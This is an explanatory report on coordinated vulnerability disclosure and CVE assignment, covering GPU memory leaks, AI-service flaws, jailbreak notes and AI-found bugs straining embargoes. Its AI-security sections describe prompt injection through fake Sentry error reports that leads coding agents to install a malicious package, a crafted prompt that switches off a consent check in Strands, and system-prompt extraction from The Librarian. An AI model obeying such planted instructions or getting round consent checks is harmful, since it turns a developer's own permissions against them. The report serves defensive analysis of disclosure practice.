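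Separate CVE IDs would have let each vendor's record list its own affected products and fixes. A single ID made the case easier to search for, but the name LeftoverLocals and CERT/CC's case number already did that. AMD later disclosed a leak from global memory, the GPU's larger main store, as CVE-2024-36353. That flaw was in AMD's Linux drivers, and AMD's *CROSS-PROCESS GPU MEMORY DISCLOSURE* lists Linux kernel 6.10 as the first version with the mitigation. An administrator can check a kernel version much more easily than the status of CVE-2023-4969 on an unspecified GPU.

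### A different state for each vendor

Householder's report proposes Vultron, a set of rules for tracking a case with many participants. CERT/CC's *CVD Case State Model* describes part of Vultron with six letters, each standing for an event. A letter is capitalized if its event has happened and lower-case if it has not.

| Letter | Event |
|---|---|
| V | The vendor knows about the flaw |
| F | A fix is ready |
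| D | Users have installed the fix |
| P | The public knows about the flaw |
| X | An exploit is public |
| A | Someone has observed attacks |

The first three events must happen in order, because a vendor cannot prepare a fix for a flaw it does not know about, and users cannot install a fix that does not exist. This leaves four possibilities: vfd, Vfd, VFd and VFD. The last three letters can combine in eight ways, so the model has 4 × 8 = 32 states.

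CERT/CC's *Vultron Process Models* treats the first three letters as specific to each participant and the last three as common to the whole case. Each of the four affected GPU makers can be in one of four states, and the shared letters have eight possible combinations, so the case could be in any of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 8 = 2,048 states.

The last two days of the LeftoverLocals embargo make a small example.

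| Product | 15 January 2024 | 16 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT | Vfd pxa | Vfd PXa |
| Qualcomm phone that can receive the patch but has not installed it | VFd pxa | VFd PXa |
| Apple device with an A17 processor | VFD pxa | VFD PXa |
| Apple MacBook Air (M2) | Vfd pxa | Vfd PXa |

On 16 January, Trail of Bits published its account and its demonstration code together, which changed two letters for every device: P (the public knows about the flaw) and X (an exploit is public). The first three letters, which track whether the vendor knows, whether a fix is ready and whether it has been deployed, stayed the same. A phone with an A17 was already safe, while owners of the AMD card and the M2 laptop had a publicly known flaw and no fix from the vendor. The lower-case "a" means that no attacks have been observed, but this is weak reassurance because GPUs do not normally log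 this kind of access and victims have little chance of noticing it.

The RX 7900 XT moved to VFd PXa (fix ready but not deployed) when AMD released its Windows driver in June 2025. If AMD's mode counts as the fix, a computer reaches VFD (fix deployed) only after its administrator installs the driver and turns the mode on. A single status for each vendor would still be too coarse, because Apple's products were at different stages and need two rows.

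The machine-readable version of CERT/CC's note has only two statuses, affected and not affected, so it doesn't show which affected vendors have a fix. It gives Google neither status and omits Qualcomm, although the note's text names Qualcomm as affected. Vultron could record these differences, but CERT/CC describes it as a research project that is not ready for production use.

### One date for fast and slow vendors

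Publication changes the state of every vendor's case at once, so participants have to agree on one date, even if it suits some of them badly. Householder advises them to accept the shortest embargo anyone proposes and then negotiate an extension. If one party wants 30 days and another wants 90, both agree on the first 30. The LeftoverLocals participants did something similar when they moved their December date to January.

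Householder also allows an embargo to end once enough vendors have fixes, even if others do not. The report does not define "enough" precisely, but suggests considering the vendors' market shares, how fixes reach users and the possible harm to critical services. On 16 January 2024, Imagination had a fix for its customers, Apple and Qualcomm had fixes for some devices, and AMD had released nothing, so there was little basis for saying that enough vendors were ready.

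Delaying publication until AMD had released its fixes would have been worse. An embargo lasting until the RX 7900 XT had its Windows driver would have taken 636 days, and some older AMD cards would still have had no update. Publication also let operators reduce the risk without a patch, by not sharing a GPU between people who did not trust each other. The demonstration code saved attackers time, though the basic test was so short that many of them could have written it from a description alone.

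The participants could also have split the case and disclosed the flaw in the faster vendors' products first. CERT/CC's *Case Splitting and Merging* warns that an early announcement can reveal the same flaw in products whose fixes are not ready. That would almost certainly have happened here, because if Apple had announced that its GPUs did not clear local memory, anyone could have tried the same test on an AMD card.

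### Owners who cannot tell

CERT/CC advises GPU users to keep their devices up to date and read the vendors' statements, but it last updated its note on 17 January 2024, the day after publication. The note links to AMD's bulletin, which AMD has revised many times since. Apple's statement, however, names only two families of processors, so owners of older iPhones and Macs can't learn from it whether an update has fixed their devices.

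Trail of Bits had to retest the iPad Air to learn that it appeared to be patched. The company's test code is public, so a technically skilled owner could run the same check. If the marker appears, the device leaks, but a test that doesn't find it is less conclusive, because a driver like Mesa's may clear the memory most of the time and still leave a brief gap.

An accurate record of the installed driver is not enough to confirm that an AMD system is protected, because the protective mode may still be off. The administrator has to check that setting separately. Someone renting time on a shared server usually cannot check it and has to ask the operator.

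## AI assistants and hosted models: which flaws get a CVE identifier

People who use a hosted AI assistant cannot inspect its software, and the company that runs the assistant can change it at any time without releasing a numbered version. CVE records suit software that people install, because readers mainly use the records to find out which versions to replace.

Since January 2025, CERT/CC has published several notes on AI services. It gave CVE IDs to four of the six flaws it described in an assistant called The Librarian, but none to methods of bypassing the content safeguards of ChatGPT and other chatbots. CERT/CC does not explain the difference in the notes, though the cases suggest which kinds of flaws it considers eligible for a CVE ID.

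### The Librarian's web tool and its instructions

The Librarian is an AI assistant that manages a user's e-mail, calendar and documents through services such as Gmail and Google Drive. Aaron Portnoy of the AI security company Mindgard found that the assistant's tools also let users access the systems of TheLibrarian.io, the company that runs it.

The four flaws with CVE IDs all involve `web_fetch`, the tool the assistant used to open web pages. CERT/CC's *The Librarian does not secure its interface* (2026) explains that a signed-in user could have the tool open addresses inside the company's internal network, which outsiders cannot normally reach. This is server-side request forgery, the category CISA mistakenly gave to Ray's missing authentication. An attacker could use it to look for internal services, read information about the company's cloud servers, list the programs running on them,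 and reach the login page of a database tool.

The language model had little to do with this. A link preview feature could contain the same mistake, where it would clearly deserve a CVE ID. The mistake received four IDs here. The CVE rules allow separate IDs because the company could have protected the database tool and the list of programs separately, even though a block on internal addresses would have closed most of the routes at once.

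The other two flaws have only CERT/CC's own numbers, VU#383552.1 and VU#383552.2. They let a user obtain the system prompt through the image and document tools. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. TheLibrarian.io replied that "prompt content is not a secrecy boundary in our threat model".

That reply probably explains the missing CVE IDs. The CVE Program counts a violation of a security policy as a vulnerability, and revealing a prompt the company does not consider secret violates no policy. This reasoning works if the prompt contains only instructions about tone and tools. If the prompt contained a password, leaking it would still be harmful even if the company called the prompt public.

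CERT/CC notified TheLibrarian.io on 6 November 2025 and published its note 71 days later, on 16 January 2026. In the note, CERT/CC attributes part of the possible damage to CVE-2026-0614, which the note does not list, and refers to four flaws with VU numbers when there are two. These errors are probably left over from a draft that divided the flaws differently, and CERT/CC did not correct them when it revised the note in March.

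### Checking a fix without a version number

CERT/CC's *CVE-2026-0612* (2026), the CVE record for one of the flaws, states that the company has fixed it "in all versions of TheLibrarian". Because TheLibrarian is a hosted service, this means the one copy that the company runs, so customers have no update to apply and no installed version for a scanner to check.

TheLibrarian.io withdrew the tools and now uses another company's service to fetch web pages. If those requests start on the other company's network, they should not be able to reach The Librarian's internal addresses. That would be a more reliable fix than a list of forbidden addresses, which an attacker might get around.

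Portnoy could repeat the original requests to see whether they still work. But neither Portnoy nor a customer can tell whether another internal tool has the same weakness, or whether someone used `web_fetch` to break in before the fix. Only the company's logs could show whether that happened, and customers do not know which period to ask about because CERT/CC's note gives no date for the fix.

Google gave its customers that information after a flaw in Vertex AI, its service for running models from several developers, caused it to mishandle a web request header. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* list the repair for Anthropic's models at 12:45 a.m. Pacific time on 26 September 2025 and for the whole service by the evening of 28 September. Customers didn't need to take any action, but they could use these times to identify and examine the requests they had sent before the repair.

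An open-source project without numbered releases is easier to check than a hosted service. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7235* (2026) concerns an AI agent project that updates continuously, so the record identifies the affected code by a commit hash. Anyone with a copy of the code can compare that copy with the project's history. The closest equivalent for a hosted service with private code is a date and time, but customers have to trust the company about what changed.

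### Content safeguards and seven notified companies

A jailbreak is a request worded to make a model produce material its developer meant it to refuse. Vendors and finders disagreed about how to classify jailbreaks well before CERT/CC took up the subject. In December 2023, the Zero Day Initiative reported that ChatGPT could be led to describe people in a picture, against OpenAI's policy. OpenAI replied the same day that its bug-bounty programme did not cover such flaws. The Zero Day Initiative published the case under its own number with a CVSS score of 6.5.

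CERT/CC handled a similar report a year later. It notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) 45 days later, without a CVE ID. Its staff had reproduced the bypass several times in a row. OpenAI thanked the finder and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust, and CERT/CC recorded the flaw as mitigated.

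The next case involved most of the large chatbot developers. David Kuszmar and Jacob Liddle each found a jailbreak that worked on many services with almost the same wording. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), numbered VU#667211, lists eight affected services for Kuszmar's finding and seven for Liddle's. CERT/CC took the similar wording as evidence that many AI systems share a weakness.

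No shared library contained the mistake, so each developer had to change its own service. They did not get the same amount of time.

| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it (2025) | Days before publication on 25 April |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 |
| X | 8 April | 17 |

Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies, although its Copilot is listed as affected by both bypasses. CERT/CC may have contacted Microsoft in some other way.

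CERT/CC says various vendors sent statements and changed their services, but only DeepSeek's statement appears in the note. DeepSeek called the finding "a traditional jailbreak attack" and said it was not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. It also said the internal settings and system prompt in the example it received were hallucinations, text the model had made up. Outsiders cannot check this, because only DeepSeek knows what its real prompt contained.

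The note marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first bypass, but its main text lists DeepSeek among the affected services. The status reflects DeepSeek's view that a jailbreak is not this kind of vulnerability. A reader who sees only the status might conclude that the bypass failed on DeepSeek's model, which the company did not claim.

Anyone with an account could retry the reported wording, so these fixes look easier to test than The Librarian's. If the wording still works, the flaw is still there. But a failed retest doesn't show that the flaw is fixed, because a model can give different answers to the same request, and the developer may have blocked that wording but not close variants.

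### What the CVE rules leave open

The CVE rules do not let a CNA refuse to assign an ID to a flaw just because it involves AI. The edition that took effect in 2024 recommended an ID if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if people other than the supplier needed to act or assess their own risk. A flaw in a hosted service can therefore qualify even after the supplier has fixed it. CVE records also have a tag for flaws that exist only in a hosted service, which indicates that there is nothing to scan for on the user's machine.

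Under these rules, CERT/CC could have justified assigning a CVE ID to the jailbreaks. It wrote that they bypass the "security and safety guidelines" of every affected service, which sounds like a policy violation. But it also called them low in severity on their own, and a jailbreak of a simple chatbot gives the attacker text but no access to anyone else's data. CERT/CC seems to reserve CVE IDs for cases where an attacker gets past a limit on access to data or computers.

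OpenAI's products fit this pattern too. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Opening a malicious folder could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. The flaw received CVE-2026-19591, and OpenAI released an update. Unlike the ChatGPT users of 2023 and 2025, Codex users had software to replace.

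CERT/CC's staff described their experience with AI flaws in August 2024, in *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems*. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that coordinators had begun to bring AI flaws into their existing process. At the time, CERT/CC's best-known AI cases still looked much like ordinary software flaws. CERT/CC had published the LeftoverLocals and Keras notes, and in both cases an engineer could point to the memory or the function at fault. It sent OpenAI the ChatGPT report four months after the paper came out.

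### Sentry Seer

On 16 September 2026 CERT/CC published VU#212479 under the title "Sentry Seer vulnerability allows attacker-controlled input to be executed in a privileged environment". Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps, and Seer is its AI agent for finding the causes of those errors. Seer reads these reports, which can contain text from anyone who uses the website.

Judging by the title, the flaw is the same kind as the one in The Librarian's web tool. An outsider's input should not run with special privileges, whether a language model or an ordinary program passes it on, so the flaw would justify a CVE ID under the CVE definition. Sentry was the obvious company to fix it because it makes both the service that collects the reports and the agent that reads them. If the privileged environment was on Sentry's own servers, customers would have the same trouble checking the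 fix as The Librarian's users.

Companies can also be reluctant to issue CVE identifiers for flaws in online services that don't involve AI. On 23 December 2025, GitHub Security Lab told Sentry that a signed-in user of one organisation could read another organisation's error data. The flaw did not involve an AI model. Sentry fixed it by 2 January but decided not to issue a CVE, so GitHub assigned CVE-2026-26004 itself on 10 February.

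### One prompt injection, two descriptions

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material a model will read, such as a web page or document. A separate case involving Sentry shows that the same attack can look like either a limitation of the model or a flaw in a product.

Websites that use Sentry carry a public address to which visitors' browsers send error reports. Because the address is public, a stranger can send a false report. The attack that the security company Tenet described works in these steps:

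1. The attacker sends a false error report containing text that resembles instructions for diagnosing the error.
2. A developer asks a coding agent, such as Claude Code or Cursor, to look into recent errors.
3. The agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The model takes the attacker's text for genuine guidance, and the agent runs a command with the developer's own permissions.

In Tenet's demonstration, the command installed a malicious package. SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* reports that Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry addresses, and that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code. The test runs are better evidence of danger than the exposed addresses, which are public by design.

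One view is that this is a model limitation, because the model failed to distinguish an error description from an instruction. Developers can train models to do this better, but nobody can promise that a model will never make the mistake. Sentry's response came close to this view. Tenet notified Sentry on 3 June 2026, and by 12 June Sentry had added a filter for one specific string. According to Forkast, Sentry declined to address the root cause on its platform and called such a change "technically not defensible".

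The filter is a narrow mitigation, because an attacker can reword the instruction. Sentry's position was still reasonable, since its customers need to see what an error report says and it cannot recognise every sentence that some model might obey. Tenet argues that the risk extends to any agent that reads outsiders' text through MCP, so a fix by Sentry alone would leave other sources open to the same attack.

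Treating the attack as a product flaw means assuming that the model will sometimes follow instructions from an untrusted source, then finding the code that let this lead to a command on the developer's computer. The coding agent may have installed software without asking, or it may have asked in a window that did not show the full command. Both are faults in a particular program, which has a maintainer who can fix them and a release that others can test.

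One example is CVE-2026-78379, a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's set of tools for building AI agents. One of the tools runs Python code and is supposed to ask a person for consent first. According to GCVE, a crafted prompt could pass a setting through a second tool to turn off that request. Version 0.8.5 fixes the flaw. A tester can check whether that version asks for consent without showing that the model resists every malicious prompt.

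Whether the flaw behind the Sentry attack should get a CVE ID therefore depends on what the coding agent's maintainer promised. If the maintainer promised that the agent would ask before installing software, and an attacker could stop it from asking, the flaw should get one. If the developer had allowed the agent to run every command without asking, the maintainer could call the behaviour intended, as Anyscale did for Ray.

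CVE records already have a category for such mistakes. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the types of error that cause software flaws, includes an entry for failing to neutralise input used in prompts. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 vulnerabilities under it in autumn 2026. That is a tiny share of the tens of thousands of CVE records published each year, although some CNAs probably classify prompt injections by their consequences, such as code execution.

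### What 264 AI companies accept

Before reporting a flaw to an AI company, a finder has to learn whether the company wants such reports. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies. They took the companies from lists of AI products in nine categories by the market research firm Gartner, merging the entries for companies with several products. They checked security.txt files, bug-bounty platforms, search engine results and the companies' websites.

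Of the 264 companies in the sample, 96 (36%) had no way to report a vulnerability that the researchers could find. Two of these may have gone out of business, since their websites did not load. The other 168 had at least a security contact, and some offered rewards. Only 48 companies, 18% of the sample, mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The researchers divided the AI passages in those 48 policies into 422 pieces of text and sorted them by subject. Two of them independently sorted a random sample of 100 pieces and agreed closely. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.816 out of a maximum of 1. The policies varied greatly in what they accepted.

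| Subject of the report | Share of policies that accept it |
|---|---|
| Breach of an ordinary security goal, such as control over who can read data | 91% |
| Copying a model by questioning it (model extraction) | 90% |
| Inputs altered to make a model err (adversarial examples) | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 27% |
| Hallucination | 17% |

Each percentage is based on at most 48 companies, so small differences mean little, but the gap between prompt injection and jailbreaking is large enough to take seriously. Both can exploit the same weakness in a model, but prompt injection usually harms a user who did nothing wrong, while a jailbreak is the user's own attempt to get forbidden material. CERT/CC's decisions on CVE IDs follow a similar division.

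The researchers also sorted all 264 companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies have policies that say which AI reports they want, the 115 "silent" ones have policies that don't mention AI, and the 103 "restrictive" ones either reject AI reports or have no reporting channel. If all 96 companies without a channel are in the restrictive group, only seven companies had a channel and rejected AI reports. Companies seem to neglect AI reporting much more often than they refuse AI reports.

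Technical attacks are more prominent in the policies than among public incidents. Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to companies in their sample. Most incidents in the database involved content safety, which the policies most often exclude. Many companies handle harmful output through separate abuse or feedback forms, so the exclusion does not prove that they ignore it. But a finder who sends a jailbreak to the security team may get only a standard refusal.

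The sample leaves out many projects in this field. Gartner's lists serve companies that buy software, so they may not include volunteer projects. A published reporting channel also does not guarantee an answer, as Orca found with SGLang.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure and FLARE-AI

Some researchers want a separate process for the issues that the security teams exclude. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed extending coordinated disclosure from vulnerabilities to flaws in general. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that violates a stated or implied policy on safety, security or unwanted effects. A flaw does not require an attacker, so a model that regularly gives dangerous medical advice would count.

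Under their proposal, developers would describe a model's intended use in more detail, so that others could judge whether a behaviour violates it. An independent panel would settle disputes, and automated tests would help to confirm reports. Such a panel might have helped when DeepSeek and CERT/CC classified the same behaviour differently, though a company would have to agree to show the panel evidence such as the real system prompt.

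FLARE-AI, the reporting website that can send reports to CERT/CC's VINCE system, puts part of this idea into practice. Ghosh is one of its lead developers, and Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Strom of CERT are among the paper's co-authors. The team first compared 12 existing reporting systems. MITRE's form for AI incidents had 53 fields, while OpenAI's bug-bounty form had seven. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations.

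Between June and August 2025 the team also consulted 49 people from 32 organisations, including AI developers, bounty platforms and CERT/CC. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw. Developers, for instance, need to know which version of a model someone used and whether they reached it through a website, an app or another company's product.

FLARE-AI is designed to satisfy both groups by adapting the form to the case. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Other reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30.

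The site then suggests recipients and produces a report that their software can read. Reporters can send it through the site to the recipients they choose, or download it and send it themselves. The site does not keep a copy. The finders of VU#667211 could have used it to contact all the developers on one day, whereas CERT/CC sent its notifications over more than a month. But a FLARE-AI report does not oblige any developer to reply, and CERT/CC still has to decide whether to open a case.

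The evidence that FLARE-AI works is thin so far. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found before, and the team corrected the unclear terms and missing "unknown" options that the researchers pointed out. This feedback improved the form, but it isn't evidence that more flaws get fixed. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work whether the site leads to more reports, quicker assessment or better coordination.

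The team acknowledges other limits. Most of the people it consulted worked in North America or Europe. Large companies can connect their systems to machine-readable reports more easily than small companies can. Someone could also misuse the site to flood recipients. FLARE-AI does not produce the incident reports that regulators may require.

Making reports easy to distribute also puts embargoes at risk. A finder has good reason to report a jailbreak to ten developers at once, but a flaw like The Librarian's concerns a single company. If the finder also sends that report to an incident database on the same day, the flaw could become public before the company has acted. Because the finder chooses the recipients, the site needs to make clear which of them publish what they receive.

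### Should CVE cover model behaviour?

One argument against widening CVE to cover jailbreaks is that its counting rule is hard to apply to them. The rule gives flaws separate IDs if a developer could fix each one independently. That works for two mistakes in two functions, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted together, and nobody can say in advance whether training against one jailbreak will stop another. If each new wording got its own ID, a program that generates variants could fill the catalogue. If all of a model's jailbreaks shared one ID, the record would stay open for as long as the model existed and give readers very little information.

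CVSS also fits these flaws badly. The Zero Day Initiative reached a score of 6.5 for its ChatGPT case by rating the loss of confidentiality "High" for text that a model had generated about a picture. A stolen customer database would get the same rating. Content policies also differ between developers. One company may advertise the kind of story that another company's model must refuse, so the same output would be a vulnerability in only one of the two models.

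Supporters reply that the cause of a failure should matter less than its result. Piao and colleagues illustrate this position with a command that leaks sensitive data, which in this view is a vulnerability whether the attacker tricked a database or a language model. Companies that build on a hosted model can also act on a warning by removing a tool, requiring approval for certain actions or choosing another model. They need a common name for the problem to discuss it with their supplier.

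The objection about versions applies to hosting, not to models themselves. DeepSeek and other developers publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone can keep an exact copy and repeat a test years later. Even a hosted tool can get CVE IDs without a public version number, as The Librarian's web tool did when it received four.

The supporters are right about agents and largely wrong about chatbots that only produce text. A workable test is to assume that the attacker controls everything the model writes, then consider what the attacker gains. The attacker gained access to a company's internal network through The Librarian, and could use Strands to run code that a person was supposed to approve. Both products failed to enforce a limit that does not depend on the model's judgement, and both flaws deserved CVE IDs. With an ordinary chatbot, the attacker gains only the text, and a CVE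 record adds little to the number that CERT/CC already gives the case.

Jailbreaks matter regardless of this test, since instructions for a weapon could do more harm than a list of programs on a start-up's server. A useful record of a jailbreak would need different information from a CVE record, such as the model and date of each test, how many attempts succeeded, and whether reworded requests still worked after the developer's change. VU#667211 contains none of these details, so a researcher who repeated the tests today could not tell whether the safeguards had improved.

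## How AI-found vulnerabilities strain embargoes and databases

AI models now find flaws in all kinds of software faster than many maintainers and record keepers can handle them. This strains embargoes, which work only if a flaw stays private long enough for someone to repair it, and vulnerability databases, whose CVE records are useful only if someone has had time to check them.

### The cohttp case

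cohttp is a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. One of its functions turns the address in a web request into the name of a file to send back. The function removed any instruction to leave the public folder before it had fully decoded the address, so an encoded instruction could slip through. An outsider could then read files that the server was never meant to share.

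Sapphire Livingstone reported the flaw privately on 11 August 2026, according to OCaml's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). The developers published a proposed fix on GitHub on 14 August and released it in version 6.3.0 on 20 August.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, helped write the fix. Within about ten minutes of it going public, his website was receiving requests that used the same kind of encoding. Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated programs were watching public code, according to Willison (2026), who quotes his post. He then showed with his own AI agents that a slight hint about a flaw can be enough for them to find it. Claude Fable refused the task, so he used DeepSeek V4 Pro.

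The developers ended the embargo themselves after three days, when they posted the fix for discussion. For the next six days, anyone could read what was wrong, but users had no fixed release to install. Madhavapeddy had thought a week or two between a public fix and a release was reasonable. The developers could have prepared the fix in private, but it is harder to involve several reviewers that way, and four people reviewed this fix.

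The ten minutes are weaker evidence than they seem. Attackers constantly send this type of request to all kinds of websites, so nobody can rule out a coincidence without a count from an ordinary day. There is also no sign that any request obtained a file. The DeepSeek test is more convincing because it does not depend on guessing who sent the requests.

Cohttp now has a function that cleans up an address before a server decides who may see a page, but servers do not apply it by default because existing programs may depend on the old behaviour. *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)* tells developers who make such access decisions to call the function themselves. Upgrading alone closes the route to private files but may leave an access check that an encoded address can get past.

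### Fixes that give the flaw away

Attackers have always studied patches. PentesterLab (2026), which trains security testers, argues that this used to take experience and hours of reading, so defenders usually had some time after a patch was published. Now a model can explain a code change in seconds, and if the explanation is wrong, asking again takes almost no effort.

This is a particular problem for Linux, where developers often fix a flaw openly without saying why the change matters. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026) describes a case from spring 2026. Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fixes for a flaw called Copy Fail were insufficient and shared a further patch the same day. Only a closed list of Linux security engineers was supposed to know why the patch mattered. An outsider noticed it, worked out what it meant and said so publicly, which ended the embargo.

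A public fix can also expose other companies' products. The security firm Calif found a way to attack several web servers through HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers use to fetch pages. Some projects had already published fixes. Coopersmith (2026) relays in *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora* that Calif used those fixes to discover the same weakness in Envoy, Pingora and Microsoft's IIS, and warned that any capable model could turn the fixes into a working attack. The GPU makers in the LeftoverLocals case had agreed on one disclosure date, but now that models can read public code, the first vendor to publish a fix may set the date for all the others.

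### Are private reports still worth special treatment?

Valsorda concludes that the old bargain between finders and maintainers no longer makes sense. He argues that models are now as good as almost any security researcher, and that both maintainers and attackers can run them. The scarce resource is time to work out which findings are real, and an unknown outsider can't help much with that. Fox of Red Hat still defends a process based on human trust.

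If Valsorda is right, different people should keep finding the same flaws, and in at least some projects they do. In a comment that Willison quotes, Willy Tarreau, lead developer of the web traffic software HAProxy, describes duplicate reports arriving daily, which had never happened before. The two independent reports of SGLang's broker flaw are also consistent with this prediction.

ROI AI (2026), an AI vendor in the mailing-list discussion *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, disagrees. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and nobody had called any of them invalid or a duplicate. That is a small sample from a company with an interest in the answer, and maintainers who have not yet replied may still find duplicates. ROI AI's better argument is that duplicates help maintainers decide what to fix first.

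Estimates of how many reports are wrong differ widely.

| Project or person | What they reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| PHP | 15 CVEs published between 1 July and mid-October, against more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or not reproducible |
| rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage | Over 40 reports in a month, about 75% of them with something worth examining |
| Willy Tarreau | Most reports correct |
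| William Woodruff, an open-source developer | Well over a dozen reports a week, many of them real but with unclear effects on a typical user |

These figures conflict less than they seem to. PHP's total includes duplicates, which can be accurate, and one CVE can cover several reports. A report can also be "something worth examining" without qualifying for a CVE. Together, the figures suggest that invented flaws are no longer the main burden. Real but minor flaws may take up more time, because a maintainer can't dismiss them at a glance.

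rclone received about 20 security reports in its first ten years, or one every six months. More than 40 in a month is roughly 240 times that rate. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, says they took up a huge amount of time even with AI tools to sort them and draft fixes. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, was tempted to change how those projects treat flaws that models find, because of the volume and the risk of early disclosure. Stanley's projects already limit embargoes to 90 days. Woodruff, in a comment that Valsorda added to the essay, now leans much more heavily away from coordinated disclosure for the same reason.

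Maintainers can also run the models themselves, as Valsorda recommends. Willison and Alex Garcia did so for Datasette, a tool for publishing data, after an outsider reported several problems. They audited the code with three leading models, spent almost a week on fixes and released them on 11 September. Within about a week, Willison released another security fix, for a flaw that a different outsider had reported. So the audit did not remove the need for outside reports, although the second outsider may have used a model too.

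### The PHP embargo

The most demanding recent test of an embargo, in October 2026, involved PHP, the language behind about 70% of websites. Two flaws in how PHP handles memory and errors could let an outsider run code on a server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces one of them to 2024, when a developer found the first signs of it after an audit. Nobody knew then how to exploit it. The security team, which made decisions by consensus, could not agree on a fix because each option risked breaking other software or causing new problems. Work stalled for months, which the foundation calls "a structural failure".

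AI-assisted research made the problem urgent.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins an audit of PHP through an OpenAI programme |
| 11 August | Calif and OpenAI separately report the same root cause |
| 24 August | The security company Wiz reports further ways to exploit it |
| About 17 October | Amazon records an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October, about 15:00 UTC | The two CVE IDs appear on forums and social media |
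| 20 October, 19:30 UTC | The PHP project publishes its advance warning early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 UTC | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | The project releases the patched versions, a day ahead of plan |

Three teams reported the problem within two weeks, which supports Valsorda's argument. Calif worked through OpenAI's programme, so those two teams were not fully independent, but Wiz used its own system with models from Google and OpenAI. Wiz went from discovery to running code on a Drupal website in one day. According to its own timeline, it then waited four weeks for PHP to acknowledge its report, although the foundation says its security staff had treated the root cause as their top priority since 11 August.

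The flaws nevertheless stayed out of public view for 71 days while the project tried to get fixes to the largest web hosts before the public release. In *PHP had a rough week for security*, Whittaker (2026) judges that the embargo largely held and probably saved many servers. The initial wave of mass break-ins that Whittaker had expected did not come, though this may be partly luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

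People the project had trusted also caused some of the trouble at the end. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the foundation accuses Chainguard, which supplies secured versions of open-source software, of breaking the embargo. The first leak contained no technical details and gave the wrong severity score. Calif's video did more damage. Calif deleted it, but copies spread, and the foundation believes they helped others write working attacks faster. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on the day of the release.

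Neither mistake explains the earliest attack. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded it four days before the patches, which was about three days before the CVE IDs leaked. The attacker had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently. Independent discovery would further support Valsorda's argument, while theft would show the danger of telling many companies about flaws in advance.

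Fox is right about flaws like these, because operators of millions of servers could not have patched on the day of a surprise announcement, and no model could have negotiated the release date with the hosts. For ordinary reports, Valsorda is right that a long embargo takes maintainer effort and may give users very little. Their positions are closer than they sound, because Valsorda accepts a suggestion from Frederik Braun, another developer, that the most severe reports and those from trusted finders still need separate handling.

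OCaml already sorts reports by impact, asking for high-impact flaws in private but letting anyone submit low-impact ones openly. A flaw's impact is hard to judge before investigating it, and PHP's security team got this wrong in 2024. The cohttp case suggests keeping fixes for serious flaws private until the release is ready. Madhavapeddy calls for faster patches and releases, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026).

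An embargo also needs a plan in case it breaks. Red Hat treats an embargo as broken once information leaks to the public, and then discloses immediately so that customers know about the risk. PHP's maintainers held back the details because announcing them without patches would have helped attackers more than users. They published a warning first and brought the release forward by 24 hours.

### Counting CVE records

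More reports mean more requests for CVE IDs. GitHub used to take two or three days to assign one for rclone. By late August 2026 it was taking three to four weeks, and Craig-Wood was publishing security releases with "CVE-PENDING" in place of the ID. Scanners that look for CVE IDs cannot alert users to such a release until the record appears. CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order*, the introduction to a podcast, says MITRE has admitted it can no longer keep up with the volume of CVE reports.

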